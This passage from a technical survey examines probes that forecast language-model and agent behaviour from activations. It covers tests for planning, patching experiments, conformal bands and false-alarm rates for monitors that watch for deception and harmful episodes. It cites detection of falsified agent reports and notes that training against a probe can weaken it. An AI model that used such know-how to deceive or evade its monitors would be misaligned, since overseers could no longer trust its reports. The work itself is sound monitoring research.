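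The forecasts do keep some information about behaviour. He and Jiralerspong trained classifiers on real answer activations to detect behaviours such as deception, then applied them to the forecasts. For all four groups of behaviour, applying these classifiers to the neural network's forecasts gave better overall precision and recall than training a classifier directly on the prompt's activations, though some gains were small.

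### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) also predict a summary, but one they can turn back into text. They take activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the blank line between two paragraphs and use a linear map to predict the next paragraph's SONAR embedding. SONAR is a model that encodes text as a vector of 1,024 numbers and can decode such vectors back into text. A second method, which needs no training, copies the activations into a fresh run of the language model with no other context, and the model generates text from there.

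They compared the results with text that the model wrote after seeing only the first few tokens of the real paragraph. Another language model rated how well the subject and details matched the original.

| Source of the text | Similarity of embeddings | Related subject or better | Some supporting details |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 | 4% | not given |
| Linear map to embedding | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
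| Copied activations | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| First five tokens | 0.50 | not given | 17% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Pochinkov and colleagues describe this as information worth five or more tokens of future text. The linear map does well on the subject and badly on details, as expected of a conditional mean. The possible next paragraphs share a subject but differ in their details, so averaging their embeddings keeps the subject and blurs the details. The second method, which writes a single continuation instead of an average, misses the subject more often but includes specific details more often.

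The table has no baseline for guessing from the previous paragraph alone. Consecutive paragraphs usually share a subject, so the 76% may mostly reflect the current topic. A smaller experiment with Gemma-2-9B partly addresses this by using 20 pairs of paragraphs on different topics. When Pochinkov and colleagues copied activations from shortly before the break between paragraphs, the resulting text's similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12. The average was 0.48 for activations from the break and 0.65 for those from just after it. The activation at the break therefore holds information about more than the old topic. But there is little sign of the new topic before then, so in this test the look-ahead begins only at the break.

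They also tried to predict an outline of the whole answer from the activation at the end of the prompt. The predicted subject matched at least slightly in 61% of cases, but the details overlapped even minimally in only 24%. Either this small model doesn't plan whole answers or a linear map can't recover the plan.

### A regression without a clear result

In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict individual future activations but could not draw a conclusion from the result. They trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on sentences from an artificial grammar. For each number of steps ahead, they then trained a neural network to predict the last-layer activation at that step from all the activations on the start of the sentence. The error was about the same however many steps ahead the network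 predicted. Similar probes for future tokens were clearly better than chance only for the next token.

They blame the large number of dimensions in both the input and the output. For ridge regression at least, the theory suggests that the input is the problem. A long output doesn't by itself require more examples, but 24 layers of 1,024 numbers at up to 24 positions give about 590,000 inputs. Another possible reason is that sentences in the grammar can continue in several ways, picked at random. The conditional mean of a distant activation may therefore hardly depend on the start of the sentence, in which case a flat curve would be the correct answer.

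Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also object to using prediction error to measure information, because the error depends on how much the target varies. Suppose X lies anywhere between 0 and 10. A target that is always 0 can be predicted perfectly, although X contains no information about it. A target that equals X half the time and 0 otherwise has a large error, although X contains a lot of information about it. Raw error does have this problem, but R² largely avoids it. R² is 0.2 for the second target and undefined for the first, which has no variance to explain. The study divides each error by the largest error in the experiment, not by the variance of its own target, so its curves still have the problem.

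The main part of the study uses mutual information instead of probes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to estimate for long vectors, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first compress the activations. One network assigns a single code, out of 256, to all the activations on the start of a text together, and another assigns each later activation one of 64 codes. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together. These counts give one estimate of mutual information per look-ahead, scaled so that the largest is 1.

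For the artificial grammar, this number fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. For a second task, they trained models on lists of connections between numbered points, followed by a route from point 1 to point 2. On short routes, with two intermediate points, the code for the list held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. On longer routes, the information stayed fairly high for all four intermediate points. How far ahead the activations carry information therefore depends on what the task requires.

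Each of these lists contained two correct routes and at least one dead end of the same length. When the model took one correct route, the code for the list held more information about the other correct route than about a dead end. With ordinary next-token training, the ratio of these two amounts was 7.6 on short routes and 1.45 on long ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps representing alternatives. However, both correct routes end with a connection to the goal, point 2, and the dead ends do not. A code that only recorded which points are connected to the goal would therefore also hold more information about the correct routes, even if the model had not worked out either route in full.

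## Does a decodable future show that the system has a plan?

A decodable future is not enough to show that a system has a plan. A plan is an internal representation of a future course that helps cause the present action. A probe can forecast the future accurately from activations that contain no such representation.

Suppose that the left-hand corridor at the fork is dark, and that agents who turn left at second 4 switch on a lamp at second 2. A probe reads the activation at second 1 and correctly predicts a left turn. There are at least four possible explanations:

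- The context determines the future. The right-hand corridor is bricked up, so anyone who saw the agent's camera image could predict the turn.
- The probe works out the route. The activation encodes the positions of the walls and the goal, and the probe calculates the way from there.
- Features that are useful now also predict later steps. The activation records how dim the light is, which the network needs for setting the lamp, and in these mazes dim light usually means a left turn later.
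- The network has a plan. It represents the left turn, and this representation causes it to switch on the lamp.

Several of these can be true at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

### Preparing for later tokens or reusing present features

Developers train most language models to predict only the next token, so it isn't obvious why the activations should contain anything about later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two possible reasons. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that is useless there but will help later. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones.

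In ordinary training, a prediction error at one position also adjusts the computations at the earlier positions that the prediction used, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues block these adjustments in myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but their errors no longer change how those activations are computed. The resulting increase in prediction error, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

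They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each step, the network receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if the switch is on. An ordinarily trained network learned to compute each sine in advance, although this didn't help with the current output. It did so even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the sines were never needed. Myopic networks did little or no better than a network that always outputs zero.

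Ordinary text gave a different result. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. Without access to earlier positions, the loss was 5.33. Breadcrumbs alone therefore provided about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, though Wu and colleagues started these from ordinarily trained versions. All the training texts were 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not show preparation over longer distances.

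*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and the text. The paper also describes circuit sharing as a third source of features with no immediate use. A network applies the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the network may compute it at others too.

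Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-cached features explain why probes can predict later tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on all later tokens. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five steps further ahead. These maps relied more on features that mainly affected the next token than on features that mainly affected later ones. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the test used general text and a correlation over many features, so it could easily miss a few features that carry plans in particular tasks.

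Pre-caching and breadcrumbs also differ from plans. The stored sines are intermediate results and don't describe a future course. But a representation of the left turn that switches on the lamp is useful for the present action, so even myopic training could produce it. A small myopia gap therefore doesn't rule out plans that influence the next token.

### A test for information beyond the context

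A natural statistical criterion is whether the activation h improves a forecast of the trajectory y that already uses the recorded context x. h and y are conditionally independent given x if, once x is known, h does not help predict anything about y.

Lundborg, Shah and Peters (2021), in *Conditional Independence Testing in Hilbert Spaces with Applications to Functional Data Analysis*, give a test that works when any of the three is a function. For a trajectory probe, the steps are:

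1. Regress y on x. Keep each example's residual path eᵢ, the part of its trajectory that the context does not predict.
2. Regress h on x, and keep each example's residual activation uᵢ.
3. For every pair of examples, compute Γᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩.
4. Add up all these products and divide by the number of examples n. The result, T, is n times the squared size of the average product of residual path and residual activation.
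5. Centre the table Γ so that every row and column averages zero, divide it by n − 1 and find its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, and so on. If the activation adds nothing, T behaves approximately like λ₁ζ₁² + λ₂ζ₂² + …, where the ζs are independent standard normal numbers. The p-value is the probability that this sum exceeds T.

The sampling rate hardly matters once the grid is fine, because multiplying every inner product by the same constant leaves the p-value unchanged.

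Suppose that a sign lights up on one side of the fork and that agents turn to that side three times out of four. A researcher records only the sign. If h₁ is 1 before a right turn and −1 before a left turn, T averages about 266 with 100 examples, far above the 5% threshold of about 13. If h₁ is instead a copy of the sign plus unrelated noise of variance 3/4, T averages only 2.6, below the threshold of about 10.

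These figures assume that both regressions are exact. In practice, the product of their mean squared errors has to fall faster than 1/n. With 10,000 examples and residuals of variance about 1, mean squared errors of 0.01 each would be too large. Ridge regression can meet the condition. At smoothness β = 1, its squared error falls as n^(−1/(1+p)), where p is now the spectral decay of the context features. Since p is below 1, this is faster than n^(−1/2), so the product of two such errors falls faster than 1/n.

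The test detects only linear relations between the residuals. For example, if h₁ encodes whether an agent will turn but not to which side, the average path is the middle one whether or not the agent turns, so T gives no signal. Replacing each path with its kernel feature ψ(y), as in the kernel mean embedding, lets the test detect relations that are nonlinear in the path. The theory of Lundborg and colleagues covers such outputs if the regression of the features on the context is accurate enough.

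### Why no test works without assumptions

Some assumption like the condition on the regressions is unavoidable when contexts vary continuously. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that if a test's false alarm rate is at most 5% for every distribution in which h and y are conditionally independent, its chance of detecting a real dependence is also at most 5%, whatever the dependence and however large the sample.

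The fine detail of a context can contain information that a regression misses. For example, the context might be a number with thirty decimal places whose twentieth decimal determines both the activation and the turn. Given the exact context, the activation adds no information about the turn. But no regression on a realistic sample would find this rule, so the activation would seem to predict the turn beyond the context. For any real dependence and any given test, there is a case like this, with no dependence given the exact context, that the test can't tell apart from the real one.

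The problem disappears when the context has only a few possible values. If the sign has two positions, a researcher can split the data by position and test for ordinary independence within each group. Text is also discrete, but long prompts almost never repeat, so splitting the data by prompt isn't practical.

Assuming that the data are jointly Gaussian isn't always enough either. A standard partial correlation test then works if there are finitely many variables, but Lundborg and colleagues prove that no useful test exists if the context is infinite-dimensional, even if one knows the exact distribution of the contexts.

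A significant result could therefore mean that the activation contains something the recorded context lacks, or that the regressions on the context were too weak. Text-only baselines, such as the story embeddings in the last section, have the same ambiguity.

### The context already determines the activation

A language model computes its activations from the text, so if x is the full context, a perfect regression of h on x leaves no residual apart from rounding errors. T is then zero, and h adds nothing, whether or not the network has a plan. In the example with the sign, the test could succeed only because the researcher had not recorded everything the agent saw.

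The same holds for text that a model has written itself. Activations after a chain of reasoning may well predict an agent's moves better than the original prompt does, because the reasoning may state the route. Once the researcher adds the reasoning to x, the advantage disappears in principle. Activations also cannot predict the random draws that will select later tokens.

Mutual information, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use instead of probes, doesn't avoid the problem, because the text sets an upper limit on it too. They compare their figures only within one setting and don't treat them as a direct measure of planning.

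The question makes sense again if we limit the predictor. Wu and colleagues refer to a 2020 theory of usable information by Xu and colleagues, which fixes a set of permitted predictors, such as all linear maps. With squared error, the usable information in an input is how much the best permitted predictor reduces the error compared with a constant guess. Dividing this reduction by the variance of the target gives the predictor's R².

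Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. In Wu and colleagues' task, the input x fully determines sin(10x), but the correlation between them is below 10⁻²⁰, so the input contains practically no usable information about the sine for a linear predictor. After the first layer, a linear probe can decode the sine. Since a linear probe cannot compute a sine itself, the network must have made that information usable.

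The revised criterion is that a given kind of predictor forecasts better from the activations than from the context. Whether this holds depends on the predictor, because one large enough to contain a copy of the network could compute the activations from the context and would gain nothing from receiving them. When the activations do help, the computation that makes them more useful than the context may include making a plan, but it may also be just recognizing the topic or finding the goal on a map.

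### Forecasting one model from another

If a forecast depends on a model's private plan, a different model's activations should be much less useful for making it. He and Jiralerspong gave the same prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, and used its activations to predict the average answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. With 100,000 training prompts, the R² values were:

| Model to predict | Probe | From Qwen2.5's activations | From the model's own activations |
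|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Ridge | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 | Neural network | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 | Ridge | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 | Neural network | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Qwen2.5 has no access to Qwen3.5's internals, yet probes on its activations reach 94% of the R² that probes on Qwen3.5's own activations do. Qwen2.5's activations also help predict which prompts lead Qwen3.5 to give varied answers. With the Gaussian forecasts, the rank correlation between predicted and actual variation was 0.77 using Qwen2.5's activations and 0.83 using Qwen3.5's. Most of what these probes forecast must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the prompt.

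The remaining difference is real, since it is many times larger than the variation between repeated runs. The neural probe leaves about 35% more variance unexplained when it uses Qwen2.5's activations instead of Qwen3.5's. Part of this difference could come from a plan that only Qwen3.5 has. But Qwen3.5 may also understand the prompts better, and its prompt activations come from the same layer as the answer activations, so the map between them may be easier to learn.

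A small difference doesn't show that there is no plan, either, because two models trained on similar text may form similar plans for the same prompt. A more informative test would use prompts that the two models respond to differently, and check whether each model's activations predict its own response better than they predict the other model's.

### What the usual controls rule out

Other common controls also address only some of the rival explanations.

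| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score comes from noise or from a leak between training and test data | Any real regularity, including persistence and task difficulty |
| Untrained network | The score comes from input information that survives random processing | Any learned feature, including breadcrumbs |
| Text-only predictor | A predictor of that strength can forecast the future from the context | Stronger text predictors would do as well |
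| Another model's activations | Any capable reader's activations would do as well | The model reads the prompt better, or has activations that are easier to map to the target |

Shuffled labels are the weakest of these controls. A flexible probe can also score well by memorizing, a risk for which Ma and Rui cite Hewitt and Liang. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a fixed random label. A probe that learns these labels can memorize, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the network.

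An untrained network is a fairly demanding comparison, because its random weights still pass on information about the input, and a probe can learn regularities of the text from that. If a probe does much better on the trained network, then training produced features that help predict the future, whatever their purpose.

A readout that is itself a language model can get most of its content from the prompt. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, read phrases such as "black hole" from activations. They used the activation to pick a possible first token, and the language model completed the phrase with access to the prompt. Given the correct first token, it completed the phrase correctly in 89.9% of cases. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked the candidate phrases by how well they matched the activation, ignoring how likely the model was to write them. They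 also replaced the representation of one phrase with that of another, and the model's answers shifted in the predicted direction.

### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model does not use

None of the controls in the table can show that the network uses what the probe reads. Showing this requires changing the activations, which Ma and Rui did with rhyming couplets, where the future event is easy to recognize. The first line ends in a word such as "fright", and the model has to end the second line with a rhyme.

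Linear probes at the line break could predict the second line's rhyme in the largest models of all three families tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3). Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They ran a model on a first line with a different rhyme, copied the activation at one position and layer from that run into the original run, and let the model write the second line.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 made 63% of the second lines rhyme with the other word (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). Patching the last word of the first line worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break became effective. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although the probes could decode the rhyme there. These two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

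Ma and Rui also traced how the information reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of any single attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention, had no measurable effect. Replacing five heads together changed the rhyme in 46% of cases. In a stricter version, where these five heads passed on only what they had read from the last word, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

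The experiment shows that a successful probe can read information that has almost no effect at that position. It gives weaker support for a plan in Gemma-3-27B, because the line break may hold only the sound that the second line has to match, and the model may choose the word when it reaches the end of that line. Ma and Rui measured whether the final word changed its rhyme, not whether the words before it changed to suit a new ending. The results for the other two models don't rule out planning, because these models could plan at another position.

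### Two causal criteria for planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also require an effect on the steps in between. They use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A direction counts as evidence of planning if it meets two criteria:

- It encodes a future token, meaning that the token is among the top candidates when one passes the direction through the model's output layer.
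- Subtracting it changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the future token from the output.

An earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues is the model case of planning. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Its second line normally ended in "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it ended in "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. Gemma-2-2B also completed the couplet with "habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no direction that met both criteria. The directions for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model appears to have improvised.

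On simple programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, and it used a sorting rule containing the number 1. A direction for "1" was active just before the comma that introduces this rule, eight tokens before the model wrote the "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this direction, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the rule, and the program failed its test.

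The criteria leave a case undecided if the future token already occurs in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense. These exclusions are sensible, but a case can still meet the criteria too easily, because changing the next token often changes the rest of the output too. After the model closes the bracket, there is no sorting rule left for "1" to appear in. The direction may therefore have acted only on the choice between comma and bracket.

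Another of their examples is more doubtful. The task is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. In the benchmark's usual wording, "find" comes before "the nth tetrahedral number". A language model's activation at one word can't depend on later words, so if the prompt kept that wording, the activation at "find" can't contain a plan for this formula.

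### Patching a maze

Arghal and colleagues, whose decoder predicted up to ten moves of a maze agent, also tried to change the agent's moves. They paired each maze with a version in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that no move was optimal in both. Then they copied activations from one version into the other. If the copied activations controlled the agent's choice, its next move should have changed.

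Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, even at the positions and layers from which the probes had decoded the map and the plan. Patching all layers at once did change the move, but according to the main text only at the map tokens or the token just before the answer. In a control that copied activations between mazes with the same best move, the agent kept its move in all 144 runs, so the patches did not simply disrupt the model.

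The success with all layers is weak evidence about planning. Replacing every layer at the map's tokens has almost the same effect as showing the model a different map, and replacing every layer just before the answer can copy a decision the model already made in the other run. The failures with single layers are also hard to interpret, because Arghal and colleagues tested only three layers, one at a time, and the unpatched layers and positions may have held copies of the same information.

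The patches also changed where the agent or the goal was, not just the route. A test for a plan would have to change the intended route without changing the network's information about the maze.

### What would justify the word "plan"

The agent with the lamp shows what such an experiment could look like. At second 1, a researcher takes an agent that is about to turn left and replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from an agent that is about to turn right. There are four possible results:

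| Lamp at second 2 | Turn at second 4 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Right | A plan, if further checks agree |
| Off | Left | A feature that controls only the lamp |
| On | Right | Information stored for later, with no effect on the present action |
| On | Left | Information the network doesn't use here, or also holds elsewhere |

Even the first result needs two more checks. First, the edit may have changed what the network represents about the maze, such as the goal's position, and the agent may then have chosen a new route based on that. Probes for the goal and the walls should therefore give the same readings before and after the edit, and the agent should still answer questions about the maze correctly. Second, the agent may have changed route because its lamp was off, if agents avoid dark corridors without a lamp. The researcher can test this by switching the lamp on by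 hand after the edit. An agent that plans to turn right should still turn right. For a language model, the equivalent test is to restore the original next token and see whether the new ending still appears.

Trajectory probes can make the prediction more precise. If an edit adds a vector a to the activation, a linear probe B predicts that the average path will change by (Ba)(t) at each time t. Researchers can compare this with the measured difference between rollouts with and without the edit. If the edit raises h₁ from −0.5 to 0.5, the average path should change by r(t), which is zero before second 4 and one metre after second 6. With 100 rollouts of each kind, the expected squared error in the measured change is about 0.07, compared with 4.67 for the squared length of r(t). A match over the whole path would be much harder to explain as a side effect than a single changed move. Since many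 maps can forecast equally well, a should be the difference between two real activations, not a direction taken from the probe's weights.

The word "plan" is justified when several kinds of evidence agree. The probe should predict the course of events on new tasks better than a strong text-only predictor or a probe of another model's activations. An edit to the network's activations should change both the present action and the later course in the way the probe predicts, while leaving the network's information about its surroundings intact. The later change should remain when the researcher restores the original present action. Edits of the same size in random directions should not produce the effect, and neither should patches from agents with the same plan.

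## How well can such a probe warn of long-horizon intent?

A trajectory probe can flag episodes for closer review, but when harm is rare, most of its alarms will be false unless its false-alarm rate is far below 1%. Even a correct warning only predicts an outcome and doesn't show that the system intends it. To show intent, one has to block the expected route to the outcome and see what the system does.

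### Detecting an effect before estimating it

An overseer may first want to know whether early activations carry any information about a later outcome. Testing for this can take much less data than estimating how the outcome depends on those activations.

Suppose the outcome is one number with a noise variance of 1, and that it depends on the activation only through 100 known axes at most, each rescaled to variance 1. An unpenalised probe fits one coefficient per axis. With n examples, noise adds about 1/n to the expected square of each coefficient, so the squares add up to about 100/n even if there is no effect. The probe's excess error is also about 100/n. But with no effect, the sum of squares has a standard deviation of only √200/n, or about 14/n, because chance errors on different axes partly cancel. A test can subtract the known average from the sum and check whether the remainder is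 too large to be chance.

With 10,000 examples and no effect, the sum averages 0.0100 with a standard deviation of 0.0014. An effect that explains a variance of 0.005 raises the average to 0.015, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it about 90% of the time. But the probe's excess error is still 0.01, twice the variance the effect explains, so it forecasts worse than a constant guess. Reducing that error to a tenth of the explained variance would take 200,000 examples.

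*Minimax adaptive tests for the Functional Linear model* (Hilgert, Mas and Verzelen, 2012) proves that the gap between detecting an effect and estimating it is general when the outcome is a single number. With k known axes, the smallest detectable effect is of order √k/n times the noise variance, whereas the estimation error is of order k/n. With unlimited axes, smoothness β and spectral decay p, the smallest detectable effect falls as n^(−2β/(2β+p)) if β is more than 3.5 times p, and the error of the best forecast falls as n^(−β/(β+p)). For β = 2 and p = 1/2, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes 13 times as much data, while cutting the forecast error to a tenth takes 18 times as much.

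Their test tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and more principal components and corrects for the number of attempts, so the user doesn't need to know β or p. This raises the smallest detectable effect by a factor of order √(log log n), about 1.6 for 100,000 examples, and they prove that no test can avoid this increase without knowing β and p. With Gaussian noise, the false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size. For other noise, their proof limits the number of components to n^(1/4)/(log n)⁴, which is below 1 for any realistic dataset, so the theorem is only a guide to rates and doesn't provide a usable guarantee.

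For trajectories with total noise variance V, the same calculation gives a threshold of order √k V/n or less. *Robust Global Testing for Mean Functions* (2026) finds a similar gap between detection and estimation for an average path with one derivative, measured once per episode. Detecting a squared deviation one-tenth as large takes 18 times as much data, while reducing the squared error of the estimated path to one-tenth takes 32 times as much.

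A significant result is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Kutta and colleagues point out that tests which avoid inverting the covariance can measure only a tiny difference between two maps that are far apart. They also note that with enough data, a test for exactly zero effect will nearly always reject, because hardly any effect is exactly zero. The test also pools thousands of episodes, so it can show a developer that early activations predict file deletions in general, but a warning about one episode requires a forecast for that episode.

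### A trajectory probe or a classifier for one event

An overseer can train a trajectory probe first and choose what to forecast later. Ridge predictions are linear in the targets, so the same fit works for any quantity the overseer can compute from the stored futures. After an unexpected incident, for example, the overseer could define a new event, label the old recordings and get forecasts without refitting the probe.

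This works only if the recordings include the relevant quantity and the event occurs in them. If no training rollout contains the event, every forecast of it is 0. If the event happens once in 1,000 rollouts, 10,000 rollouts will contain about ten cases, which is very few to learn from.

A classifier for one named event can do better on that event than a whole-path probe, because its developer can choose the layer, penalty and error measure to suit the event and collect more positive examples. Johannes and Schenk, for example, choose the amount of regularization with a rule that depends on which summary of the map they want to estimate. A single penalty for the whole path is a compromise and may suppress the low-variance direction that a particular event depends on.

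Training a classifier directly on the prompt's activations doesn't always work best, though. As described earlier, He and Jiralerspong predicted behaviours better by applying classifiers to a forecast activation. This may be because their forecasting model needs no behaviour labels, so it can learn from many more prompts than a classifier can. An overseer who already knows which event to watch for could try both methods and compare them on new tasks.

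### A band for the average path or for the next path

A forecast is more useful with a band showing its margin of error. A confidence band, which is meant to contain the conditional mean, is easy to confuse with a prediction band, which is meant to contain the path the agent will actually take.

Dette and Tang (2021), in *Statistical inference for function-on-function linear regression*, construct the first kind with a bootstrap. They refit the model many times with random weights on the training examples, record the largest change in the predicted curve each time, and use the 95th percentile of these changes as the band's half-width. They call this a simultaneous prediction band, but it covers the conditional mean. At the fork with h₁ = 0, such a band would shrink around the middle path as the data grow and exclude both places where agents end up. Their theory also assumes that noise at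 different moments is uncorrelated, which is not true of an agent that turns and stays on one side.

Conformal prediction gives the second kind of band. It sets the width from the probe's errors on episodes that played no part in training. *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data* (2013) was an early application to whole curves, and represented them by a few coefficients. *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021) gives a simpler method based on the largest gap between a curve and its prediction. For a trajectory probe, the steps are:

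1. Train the probe on one set of episodes and keep m others for calibration.
2. For each calibration episode, find the largest gap between the real and predicted paths at any time.
3. Sort the m gaps. For 90% coverage, take the one in position 0.9(m + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Draw the band from q below the predicted path to q above it.

### A band from 19 episodes

Suppose that most agents at the fork lean strongly to one side, and that 19 calibration episodes give these largest gaps, in metres:

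0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.40, 1.90.

In the last episode, the agent took the less likely corridor. For 90% coverage, q is the 18th smallest gap, 0.40, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. If a new agent has h₁ = 0.7, its predicted end point is 0.7 metres to the right, and the band runs from 0.3 to 1.1 metres. The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new episode is of the same kind as the other 19, its gap is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20.

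For 95% coverage, q is the 19th gap, 1.90, and the band includes both corridors. For 99% coverage, the method needs at least 99 episodes to give a finite band, so 19 are not enough.

The band is also needlessly wide before second 4, when every agent walks straight. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) solves this by dividing the gap at each moment by a scale s(t) and extending the band by q s(t) on each side. If s(t) is the size of the turn, with a minimum of 0.05 metres, q stays at 0.40 and the half-width before second 4 falls to two centimetres.

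The 90% guarantee is an average over all agents. With a half-width of 0.40 metres, the chance that the band contains the real path depends strongly on the activation:

| h₁ | Band at the end point, in metres | Chance of containing the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0% |
| 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0% |

The band fails for undecided agents, whose futures are the hardest to predict. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) explains that a guarantee for every input, without assumptions about the distribution, can make the prediction sets too large to be informative.

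A better error measure is the distance from the actual path to the nearest sample path, instead of to the mean. A probe that outputs a distribution can produce these samples. At h₁ = 0 the prediction set would be a narrow band around each corridor, with the middle left out. The average guarantee still holds, because conformal prediction allows any error measure as long as the researcher chooses it before looking at the calibration episodes.

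### Many look-aheads

A 95% band contains the whole path in 95% of episodes, but separate 95% intervals for each look-ahead usually do so less often. If errors at different look-aheads were independent, all the intervals would hold in 60% of episodes with ten look-aheads, and in only 0.6% with 100. With 100, an overseer who checks whether a path ever leaves its intervals would get an alarm in almost every episode.

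Making each of the 100 intervals a 99.95% interval guarantees 95% coverage overall. For Gaussian errors, this widens them from ±1.96 to ±3.48 standard deviations. But trajectory errors usually persist from one moment to the next, and if they were perfectly correlated, ±1.96 would still be enough and the wider band would be 78% too wide. Calibrating on the largest gap avoids this excess width because the calibration paths contain the correlations. The resulting band is also valid at each moment.

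In *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025) keep a separate guarantee for each look-ahead but adjust the intervals jointly to make them narrower. Separate guarantees suit someone who cares about a particular time, but an alarm for whether an agent will ever enter a room needs a guarantee for the whole path.

### When the data change

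Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration episodes and the new one carries no information. Overlapping windows from the same episode violate this requirement, so calibration should use one score per episode, or one per task if episodes within a task are similar.

A new environment can violate it too. The probe from the section on identifiability relied on the lit sign, with h₁ always 0.5 or −0.5. In the training mazes, a band of half a metre on each side contains 75% of paths. In mazes with randomly placed signs, it contains only 50%, and the old calibration data would not reveal the drop. Training a system against a probe is another such change, because it can weaken the probe's signal.

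According to *TRACE-CRC* (2026), adaptive conformal inference handles gradual changes by adjusting the target error rate as outcomes arrive, which keeps the long-run coverage right. But for long-horizon behaviour, outcomes arrive late, so the adjustments are delayed. A band can also have the right coverage over a year and still miss every harmful episode, if those are rare.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

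Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 is harmful and the probe catches 90% of these. In 100,000 episodes it then raises 90 true alarms. The number of false ones depends on how often it flags the other 99,900 episodes:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

A 2% share may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a cheap second check, but not if it shuts the system down.

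The table's assumption that the probe still catches 90% at a stricter threshold is optimistic. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive trajectories at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If 1 trajectory in 1,000 were positive and these rates applied to whole trajectories, the stricter threshold would reduce the share of alarms that were true from 2.8% to 1.9%, because catches would fall by two thirds and false alarms by only half. But the false-alarm rates were for single turns, so the rates for whole trajectories would probably be higher. The probe also detected deception in recorded behaviour, which should be easier than forecasting it.

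Repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate in the same way. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per step becomes about 5% per episode over 50 steps, which returns the overseer to the case in the first row of the table. The threshold should therefore apply to the highest score in each episode.

Conformal calibration can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% per episode, but this takes at least 999 harmless episodes. Guaranteeing a catch rate of at least 90% takes at least nine harmful episodes, with the threshold set at their lowest score. A single threshold may not meet both guarantees. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, collecting nine harmful ones takes about 9,000 episodes of ordinary use. Staged harmful episodes are easier to get, but the catch-rate guarantee then holds for real ones only if they resemble the staged ones.

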